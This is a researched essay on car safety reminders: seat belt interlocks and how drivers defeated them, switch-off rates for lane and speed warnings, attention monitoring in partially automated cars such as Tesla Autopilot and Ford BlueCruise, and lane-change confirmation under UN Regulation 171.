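Cars from 1972 and 1973 had a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. People silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore required an interlock on all 1974 models, as a stopgap until carmakers could fit air bags or other automatic protection. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine started only if people sat down before fastening their belts, which defeated both tricks.

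NHTSA had tested seat belt interlocks in only one study, on rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars without a reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

At first, the interlock appeared to work much better than the buzzer. In a 1975 study that the Board summarises, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars. But *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) found that the effect faded. Observers on street corners in 19 cities recorded that the share of people in the front of 1974 cars who wore both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 35% in June 1975.

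The figure had already fallen to 41% by October 1974, when Congress acted, so the repeal can't explain most of the decline. Shoulder belt use in 1973 cars stayed low and roughly level, so Americans in general weren't giving up shoulder belts. In June 1975, 43% of people in 1974 cars still wore at least a lap belt, compared with 20% in 1973 cars. The 1974 cars also had a combined lap and shoulder belt, which may account for some of that difference.

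### How drivers got around it

Westefeld and Phillips also telephoned 3,153 drivers of 1975 cars, which had different warning systems depending on when they left the factory. The earliest had the interlock. Then, for a short period, carmakers disconnected the interlock but kept a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver buckled up. Later cars had a light and buzzer that stopped after four to eight seconds.

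| System when the car was delivered | Disabled by the time of the survey | Driver tricked it | Drivers who reported wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 36% | 12% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 20% | 16% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| None | – | – | 24% |

Belt use was higher with the continuous buzzer than with the interlock, the strictest system. This was also true among drivers whom observers had seen on the road, 65% of whom wore belts with the buzzer compared with 50% with the interlock. But the researchers did not assign the systems at random, and they relied on drivers' memories of how their cars had worked when new.

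Disabling the interlock usually disabled the reminder too, so a driver who objected only to a car that wouldn't start could end up with no warning at all. Men who knew how their system was disabled most often mentioned unplugging the seat sensor, and a few mentioned cut wires. Drivers who left the system connected could sit down and buckle the belt behind their back, or hook it on the door handle.

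The systems made the most difference to drivers with no strong feelings about belts. In this group, 15% reported wearing one with the short reminder, 54% with the interlock and 69% with the continuous buzzer. Among drivers opposed to belts, no more than 13% reported wearing one with any system. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers classified drivers' attitudes using questions that included whether they tricked the system.

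### Complaints and repeal

The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly objected to having to find and fasten the belt just to move her car in or out of the garage. In *Auto Seat Belts*, she recalls that her teenage sons disabled the interlock after two weeks. She thought the dashboard light "harmless and probably helpful", but called the buzzer "obnoxious".

Members of Congress received so many angry letters that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. President Gerald Ford (1974), in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual," an objection that a quicker belt would not have answered.

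In 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, and let dealers disconnect the ones already in cars (*Public Law 93-492*). This ruled out a requirement for the continuous buzzer, the system with the highest belt use in the telephone survey the following year.

A light and buzzer lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. Drivers rarely disabled this reminder, but it did little to get them to buckle up. In a test on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for the design.

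Congress removed the limit on buzzers in 2012. NHTSA still may not require an interlock, under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*.

### Reminders that keep sounding

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has since tested longer reminders. For *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (2019), Kidd and Singer recruited 49 people who didn't always wear a seat belt and had recently received a ticket for not wearing one. Each participant drove two cars for a week each. The researchers combined the results with data from an earlier study.

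Persistent audible reminders increased seat belt use by up to 34%, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audible Seat-Belt Reminders Increase Use by 34%* (2019). They worked as well as an interlock that, according to IIHS, kept the car below 15 mph until the driver buckled up. IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* estimates that such reminders could save nearly 1,500 lives a year if every vehicle had one. *IIHS Reports Improvements in Seat Belt Reminders* later raised the estimate to almost 1,600, based on a 30% increase in belt use from reminders lasting at least 90 seconds.

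These estimates assume that the effect lasts. People who borrow a car for a week have little reason to pull out its wiring, and the 1974 interlock also seemed to work at first. But about 90% of American drivers and front-seat passengers now wear belts, so most people would seldom hear the reminder.

This may also be why participants found interlocks no less acceptable than reminders, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports. But they worried that an interlock could stop someone from driving in an emergency, or that a car with limited functions might be more likely to crash.

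In January 2025, NHTSA issued a rule requiring stronger seat belt reminders. If someone in a front outboard seat is unbelted, a warning must sound for at least 30 seconds unless the person buckles up or a second warning phase begins. At the start of the trip, a display must also show the driver which or how many rear belts are fastened or unfastened. NHTSA expects the rule to prevent about 50 deaths and 500 injuries a year. This is far below IIHS's estimate, probably in part because many carmakers had already fitted better reminders than the old rule required.

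Carmakers don't have to comply until 1 September 2028. The original deadlines were September 2026 for the front seats and September 2027 for the back, but NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), an interim rule issued in April, postponed both after carmakers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems.

A sensor manufacturer had argued that it is hard to detect a six-year-old in the back seat reliably without also causing false warnings. In the interim rule, NHTSA confirmed that a car may show the status of every rear belt on a display and sound an alarm only for people at least as large as a small adult woman. This limits the most annoying signal to occupants the car detects more reliably, but an unbelted child may not trigger it.

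### Lane warnings that drivers switch off

Drivers can usually switch off a lane departure warning without touching any wires. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) checked the settings of 2,384 cars that owners had brought to dealers around Washington, DC, for service. Nearly all of the cars could also steer or brake to stay in their lane.

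| Manufacturer | Lane system switched off | Main type of warning | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | 44% | Sound | Button |
| Hyundai | 37% | Sound | Button |
| Honda | 25% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu |
| Ford | 22% | Vibration | Button |
| Volvo | 7% | Vibration | Mostly menu |
| Mazda | 1% | Driver chooses vibration or sound | Button or menu |

The two makes that relied on sound had the highest switch-off rates, but the cars differed in many other ways, and only 41 were Kias. An earlier IIHS survey of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers found a smaller difference, with 54% of warning systems that vibrated switched on, compared with 46% of those that beeped (*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017).

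Drivers also seem to leave a system on more often when it is harder to switch off. After adjusting for manufacturer and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. But only 1% of the systems were off among 452 Mazdas with a button, so drivers who don't mind a system will leave it on even if they can switch it off with one press.

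Lane warnings interrupt ordinary driving more than automatic emergency braking does. A driver who changes lanes without signalling can set off a warning every time, while emergency braking intervenes only when a crash seems imminent. Emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars that let drivers permanently change its setting.

Switching off lane warnings probably reduces their safety benefit. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that the warnings cut relevant crashes by 11% and relevant injury crashes by 21%. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimates that if drivers had always kept them on, the benefit would have matched the larger reductions found in earlier studies. Even then, the warnings couldn't help drivers who were physically incapacitated, who made up 34% of the drivers in a sample of 631 lane-drift crashes.

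### Speed warnings

Cox and colleagues found that 70% of cars with a speed warning had at least the visual version on. Where an audible warning was available, only 14% had it on. Drivers of the other 86% had not necessarily rejected it, because some cars came with it switched off. A 2017 Mazda manual lists the warning as off by default, and 2% of Mazdas had the sound on. The sound was on in 16 of 19 Hyundais and Kias, though this is a tiny sample.

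Drivers' tolerance of an audible speeding warning depends on how far over the limit it starts. In a survey cited by Cox and colleagues, 80% of drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over, but only 30% at 1 to 2 mph over. Cox and colleagues suggest a warning based on a percentage of the limit, for example after ten seconds at 11% above it. On a 25 mph street, that warning would sound at about 28 mph, while a fixed allowance of 10 mph would permit much more dangerous speeds.

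The European Union has made speed warnings mandatory. Its rules allow a design that starts with a visual warning and adds a sound if the driver doesn't slow down. The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

Because the warning comes back on for each trip, it can still help a driver who turned it off over one annoying road. But a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off every time, and may come to do so as automatically as a train driver cancels a horn. Errors in the speed limit would make this more likely. Speed warning systems get the limit from a map, a camera that reads signs, or both, and either source can be wrong. A driver can stop a correct warning by slowing down, but if the system puts the limit at 30 when it is 50, the driver has to hold up traffic, put up with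 the noise or switch the warning off.

### What makes friction tolerable

The clearest evidence that drivers mind being unable to drive off comes from the 1975 cars. The interlock and the continuous buzzer used the same logic to detect an unfastened belt, but owners were nearly twice as likely to have the interlock disabled. A buzzer also lets the driver move the car in an emergency or if a sensor fails. Congress banned the continuous buzzer anyway.

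Drivers also care about what they must do to comply. Fastening a belt takes seconds, but the 1974 interlock in effect required people to wear it for the whole trip. In the telephone survey, 37% of drivers found the shoulder belt uncomfortable. Only 10% of those who found both parts of the belt uncomfortable reported wearing one, compared with 60% of those who found both comfortable. People who dislike belts may be quicker to call them uncomfortable, but a more comfortable belt would have removed one reason to defeat the interlock.

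Accuracy matters too, although faults alone can't explain why the interlock failed. About 11% of drivers whose cars came with an interlock or continuous buzzer reported a malfunction, far fewer than the 36% whose interlock had been disabled. Drivers who reported a fault called it minor or bothersome more often than serious. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which drivers were more willing to keep a lane system on if it detected lane markings consistently.

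A designer can compare a strict safeguard with a milder one by multiplying the share of users who keep each one on by the harm it prevents while on. A strict device that prevents 20% of crashes when on, but stays on in only half of cars, prevents about 10% overall. A milder device that prevents 12% when on, and stays on in 95% of cars, prevents 11.4%.

Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible speed warnings would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%. If only 14% of drivers kept the warnings on, and those drivers were typical, the reduction would be about 0.7%. It would be smaller if the drivers most likely to speed were also the most likely to turn the warnings off.

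## Attention reminders in cars that partly drive themselves

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. It is Level 2 on the scale from SAE International, a standards body, and examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise. These systems can fail to react to a stopped vehicle, and the driver then has to brake or steer. But the complacency experiments showed that people check a reliable machine less and less, so carmakers use repeated prompts to confirm that the driver is still paying attention.

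Like the alerter in an American locomotive, such a reminder asks for a response but not for approval of any particular manoeuvre.

### What the sensors detect

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Cars have to infer attention from what the driver's hands or eyes are doing.

A steering-torque sensor measures the turning force on the wheel. On a straight motorway, an attentive driver with a hand resting on the wheel may apply too little force to register. A driver reading a phone can trigger the sensor by nudging the wheel with a knee, much as drivers tricked the 1974 seat belt interlock. Some carmakers instead use touch sensors, which detect a resting hand but not where the driver is looking.

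A driver-facing camera estimates where the driver is looking from the position of the head and eyes. This is a closer measure of attention, but the carmaker has to decide how long a driver may look away and how long a glance at the road must last to count.

### From an icon to a lockout

The 2020 Tesla Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied used steering torque to monitor the driver's attention. If the sensor detected no force on the wheel for a while, the car went through four stages.

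| Stage | Display | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Carries on |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Carries on |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Carries on |
| 4 | Large red hands in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

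The silent first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, though the car sometimes moved on sooner or skipped stages. Designers start gently to limit annoyance and avoid startling a driver into swerving or braking hard. But a driver looking at a phone may not see a silent icon. Drivers could end the sequence by moving the steering wheel, turning a small scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk.

Slowing the car protects a driver who has collapsed, as AWS does on a train. The lockout instead penalises drivers who could have responded but didn't, by taking away the convenience that led them to stop watching.

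### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues lent the cars to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. After about 90 minutes of training, each person used the car as their own for a month while cameras recorded their hands, eyes and activities.

Drivers traveled 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

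| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alert episodes that began with hands on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the rate of first-stage alerts was 26% higher and the rate of escalated alerts 64% lower. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just under three seconds to put one back, about the same as in the first week, but they let go again about a second sooner after the alert ended. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 percentage points. So did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating and talking to passengers.

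The drivers seem to have learned what the sensor required and done other things the rest of the time. IIHS president David Harkey blames the design. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he says people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if the system trains them to think that this is what paying attention means.

Part of the change may be due to drivers learning to apply enough force to the wheel for the sensor to register, but this can't explain all of it. In 52% of first-stage episodes with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the alert began. Applying a little more force would prevent some of these alerts, so alerts with both hands off would make up a larger share of the rest. But it would not make hands-off alerts more frequent. Combining the percentages with the alert rates suggests that alerts that began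 with both hands off rose from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while those that began with hands on the wheel fell from roughly 210 to 142.

Many of the alerts that drivers received with a hand on the wheel were probably needless, and an alert can briefly make a driver who is already watching the road less attentive. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the Model 3's only display, which is in the middle of the dashboard.

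However, a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver was watching. In eight of the nine lockout episodes with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the warning sequence began. These drivers may have been too distracted to notice the warnings, or may have assumed that touching the wheel was enough. The video rarely shows which, because the researchers could not code eye movements in 11 of the 16 lockouts.

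### Whether the threat of lockout worked

The warnings changed drivers' behavior. About 4.6% of alerts escalated in the first week, compared with 0.8% in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter serious misuse, and cite a survey in which regular users found reminders mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant.

This is good evidence for the escalating sequence as a whole but weaker evidence for the lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and ten drivers never had one. No comparison group drove cars that gave the same tones without the lockout, so the tones alone might have taught drivers to respond sooner. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds, which suggests they had missed or misunderstood the message.

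The threat of a lockout could have deterred drivers even though they grew less attentive. To avoid one, they only had to move the wheel in time, and they became better at that, but the sensor could not detect whether they were looking at the road.

Replacing a few long lapses of attention with many short ones may improve safety, because long lapses are more dangerous. But IIHS points out that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. Mueller and colleagues did not measure crashes, and they analysed attention only around alerts, not over whole trips. The drivers were new to both the car and Autopilot, and a month may be too short for habits to settle.

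### More distraction in a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) looked at attention throughout each motorway drive, not just around alerts. They lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist also used steering torque to check for hands on the wheel. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update kept the automatic steering active on more stretches of road. The second made the reminder more conspicuous, with a picture of hands on a wheel, a change from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones.

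The table shows the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Software version | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
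| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers with the two earlier versions were cautious at first and less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but they became more distracted as they got used to it. Drivers with the most conspicuous reminder were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The better reminder didn't necessarily make matters worse. The researchers had recruited the last nine drivers for their motorway mileage, and their training stressed the automation's benefits, while the earlier drivers' training had stressed its limits. The figures for the earlier versions also rest on very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the analysis covers about an hour with Pilot Assist before the updates and 36 minutes after the first update. Some of the differences between Pilot Assist and driving by hand were not statistically significant.

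The most striking claim about these cars rests on little data. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports, in a correction, that an early group of ten drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of using Pilot Assist. In the later analysis by Reagan and colleagues, that group had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time using Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, or roughly four minutes in total.

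The more conspicuous reminder may still have improved the behaviour it targeted. In weeks 3 and 4, drivers without the updates kept both hands off the wheel for an average of 11.1 seconds at a time, compared with 3.8 seconds for drivers with both updates. Volvo's representatives thought the software changes would explain the difference. If so, the updates got drivers to return their hands to the wheel sooner, but those drivers still spent a third of their time on other tasks.

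### The recall of two million Teslas

In December 2023, during a federal investigation, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "weak driver engagement system" in a car whose automation encouraged drivers to trust it. Investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 of them relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

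For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing attention. The Model 3's reminder sequence allows this because its silent first stage can still be running when the car reaches a hazard that has been in view for five or ten seconds.

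These crashes show that a driver could pass the attention check and still miss a hazard in plain view. Like the railway accidents, they can't show how often the safeguard failed.

NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off while the speed control stayed on. In 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road. Measuring torque on the wheel is therefore an awkward way to check for attention, because the driver has to turn the wheel hard enough to register on the sensor but not hard enough to cancel the steering.

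Tesla's remedy was a software update that enlarged the reminder's text and, in the Model 3 and Model Y, moved the alert higher on the screen. It also made the attention checks stricter just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and near traffic signals and similar controls away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly let the warnings run until Autopilot shut off could lose access to it for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that made an accidental turn of the wheel cancel the speed control as well as the automatic steering, so the car would slow noticeably.

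A week's suspension is a much stronger penalty than a lockout for one drive, but drivers can largely avoid it by answering each reminder promptly, just as those in the month-long study learned to avoid the lockout.

By April 2024, NHTSA had opened a new investigation into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, nine of them frontal. When testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. Owners of recalled cars had to turn on the new steering setting themselves, and testers could change it while driving.

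The letter doesn't compare the twenty crashes in just over four months with the distance driven, so they don't show whether the update reduced the crash rate. The test result is more informative because it means that, with the camera covered, a driver who had learned the old timing would have had little to relearn.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of the cars, about 99%, have the update. Software can reach far more cars than a repair that owners have to book, but the figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

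### Cameras that watch the driver's eyes

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze should prevent drivers from satisfying attention reminders by nudging the wheel while looking at a phone. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways and uses a camera to monitor their gaze. If a driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes.

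*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how these reminders failed in two crashes in 2024. The five-second timer reset whenever the camera detected a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, looking away 96% of the time without getting an alert. At 75 mph, a car travels more than 160 metres in 4.9 seconds.

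In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a car stopped in the centre lane, killing the stopped car's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver was mostly looking at the screen where the navigation directions would have appeared. He looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

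Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and had probably been using her phone. The camera system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight, so she could have used her phone without getting an alert.

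Neither car braked by itself. Ford told investigators it would not expect its emergency braking to react reliably to a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night. Its adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, it is designed to ignore stationary vehicles so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges. The driver's attention was therefore the main remaining protection.

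Neither two crashes nor the federal crash database is enough to show whether cameras work better or worse than torque sensors. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. NTSB suspects that much of the gap comes from differences in reporting. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum post.

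The NTSB recommended that Ford's BlueCruise system add up short glances away from the road, recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight and time its alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that one of the drivers was drunk. NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

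Adding up the time drivers spend looking away would close the loophole, but it could bring back needless alerts. If the car gave an alert whenever a driver had looked away from the road for at least half of the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver would have received one at least two seconds before the impact. But Ford's system counts only looking through the windscreen as attention to the road, so a careful driver who spent three seconds checking the side mirrors and the next lane would set off the same alert.

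## Asking the driver to confirm a lane change

A driver should check the mirrors and the next lane before any lane change, including one that the car proposes. Some cars with partial driving automation therefore suggest a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. Unlike an attention reminder, this prompt concerns a particular manoeuvre, which the driver can refuse. Tesla made confirmation optional for American drivers in 2019. United Nations rules used to require confirmation too, but have since changed to let the car go ahead unless the driver objects.

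### Three ways to start a manoeuvre

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for partial driving automation. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets such standards for several markets. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, explains in *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) that these markets include the European Union, the UK and Japan, but not the United States when it comes to assisted driving.

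The original version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force on 22 September 2024. It divides manoeuvres into three classes by how they start.

| Class | How it starts | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a request from the car | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it and the driver agrees | The car stays in its lane |
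| System-initiated | The car gives the driver enough notice to react | The car changes lanes |

A driver-confirmed lane change uses a consent prompt, and a system-initiated one uses a veto window. In every class, the car must not start the lane change if it detects that the driver is disengaged, and the driver remains responsible for the outcome. A driver can therefore be responsible for a system-initiated lane change that they neither chose nor noticed.

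UNECE expects cars to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre themselves. It concedes that they may not fully manage this, even when the driver has confirmed the manoeuvre, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. It treats the driver's continued involvement as compensating for this. The confirmation prompt is one of the few moments when a driver could apply knowledge of the local rules, for example by refusing to overtake on the wrong side.

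### A confirmed lane change, step by step

Suppose a car on a motorway catches up with a slow lorry. Under the original regulation, a confirmed lane change goes like this:

1. The car needs a justifiable reason to propose the manoeuvre, in this case the lorry. It may not propose crossing a line that drivers aren't allowed to cross, or a move that it knows would make others brake unreasonably or swerve.
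2. The car shows a specific visual signal and leaves the driver sufficient time to answer. UNECE sets no number of seconds, but the manufacturer has to explain its timing to the authority that approves the car.
3. If the driver does not answer, the car stays in its lane.
4. If the driver agrees, the car checks again. The new lane must be clear, the reason must still exist, and the car must be able to settle into stable control after the move.
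5. The indicator normally flashes for at least three seconds before a wheel crosses the line.

After the driver confirms, the car has to check the lane again, because a motorcycle may have arrived alongside since the driver looked. The driver's "yes" only gives permission, and the car still has to refuse if the lane is no longer clear. This second check protects a careless driver from mistakes that the sensors can detect. The driver's own look matters most when the sensors miss the motorcycle, because the second check doesn't help then.

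UNECE also requires wider safety margins when the car proposes the move. In a driver-initiated lane change, the car may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. In a confirmed one, it should aim not to make that vehicle slow down at all unless traffic requires it. If the sensors detect nothing behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range. For a confirmed lane change, it must also assume that this vehicle is going 10% faster than the speed limit, up to 130 km/h. The extra margin is sensible because a driver who answers a prompt, unlike one who commands a lane change, has not chosen the moment and may have looked only at the prompt.

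A driver can confirm several movements at once if they follow one another closely and serve one purpose, such as changing lanes on the way through a junction. The series then counts as a single manoeuvre, and the car must present it in a way the driver can understand. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment did worst when automation was about to do more than they expected, so a driver who agrees to "change lanes" may overlook the turn that follows.

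### Tesla makes the question optional

Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot in 2018. On motorways, it followed the navigation route and suggested lane changes, which the driver confirmed with the turn-signal stalk. In April 2019, Tesla announced in *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* that drivers could turn off this confirmation. If they selected "No" for "Require Lane Change Confirmation", the car would change lanes without asking them.

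The car still announced each lane change on the screen. Drivers could add a chime and, in cars built after August 2017, a steering wheel vibration. They could cancel by moving the stalk or tapping a message on the touchscreen, and the car changed lanes only if it detected their hands on the wheel. Tesla had stopped asking drivers to approve each lane change and instead gave them time to cancel it. Moving the stalk, which used to approve a suggested lane change, now cancelled one.

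Seven weeks later, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019). In its tests, the car cut in front of others without leaving enough space, and the driver often had to stop it from making poor decisions. Several law enforcement representatives told the testers that the car also overtook in ways that broke state laws. For example, it passed on the right on a two-lane divided highway and sometimes failed to move back to the right-hand lane after overtaking (Engadget, 2019).

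The testers had particular trouble with fast traffic from behind. SlashGear's *Consumer Reports Is Mad At Tesla Autopilot. Again* reports that the car sometimes pulled out in front of a much faster vehicle and often braked immediately after merging in heavy traffic to make room. Drivers had to choose the automatic setting only once, and nothing reminded them afterward that the car might change lanes by itself. Jake Fisher, who directed the testing, said that "you constantly have to be one step ahead of it." According to InsideEVs' *Consumer Reports On Tesla Autopilot*, he later complained that many headlines had taken the findings out of context.

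Tesla told CNN that drivers had safely covered millions of miles with the feature. It also repeated its April claim that, "when used properly", the versions with and without confirmation offered "comparable levels of safety". Tesla based that claim on more than half a million miles that employees and volunteers had driven with confirmation off, and on its reviews of occasions when drivers took over.

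### What would have settled the dispute

Tesla and Consumer Reports could both have been right. Tesla claimed that drivers who used the feature properly were about equally safe with or without confirmation. Consumer Reports showed that the software often chose lane changes badly, but it may have chosen just as badly when drivers had to confirm. Consumer Reports' summary of the test gives no comparable results for the confirmed version, so it can't contradict Tesla's claim.

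Tesla's evidence was also weak. The phrase "when used properly" excludes drivers who weren't watching, the people a consent prompt protects best. Reviewing takeovers has a similar flaw, because drivers take over only after noticing a problem. If a Tesla cut off another car and the other driver braked, an inattentive Tesla driver would not have taken over, so there would have been no takeover to review.

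Half a million test miles is a small sample for judging crash risk. In its announcement, Tesla reported 66 million miles and 9 million completed lane changes with the feature, or about one lane change every seven miles. At that rate, the test would have included about 68,000 lane changes. If one in 100,000 caused a crash, there would be about an even chance of seeing no crashes, and the test could not reliably distinguish that crash rate from one half as high.

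To compare the two settings convincingly, Tesla would have had to assign them to drivers at random, because people who volunteer to test new software may be unusually keen or careful. It would also have had to record every proposed lane change, including those that drivers refused. Reviewers who didn't know which setting was on could then have judged from video which proposals were bad, and worked out what share of these drivers stopped under each setting, and how late. The trial would have needed to last for months, since drivers might have answered the prompts carefully only at first.

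Detecting a change in crashes would have taken more data, though not an impossible amount. If removing confirmation doubled the crash rate from one to two per 100,000 lane changes, a trial would, by a standard calculation, need about 2.4 million lane changes per group, or roughly 17 million miles, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Tesla's customers had already driven almost four times the distance needed for one group with the feature. The announcement gave the number of lane changes they had completed, but not how many suggestions they had turned down.

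### How the UN rules loosened

The original UN regulation mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the main requirements for them blank. Countries later voted 41 to none to remove these mentions from that version to prevent misreadings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. By then they were addressing such manoeuvres in amendments, which create a new version of the regulation alongside the old one.

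The first of these, the "01 series", was meant to cover system-initiated manoeuvres and driving without repeated requests to hold the wheel, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises it. It became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country objected, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows a car to change lanes without confirmation on these conditions:

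- The car is on a motorway or one of its slip roads, and its requests to hold the wheel are active.
- The driver has enough time to refuse the announced manoeuvre by some easily accessible means, or to take over.
- The car has not asked the driver to look at the road in the previous seven seconds.
- After a refusal, the car does not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

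A car could now suspend its requests to hold the wheel, or it could change lanes without asking the driver to confirm, but it could not do both at once. In early 2025, ETSC reported that the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK had raised safety questions and wanted more data before resuming talks on allowing both together.

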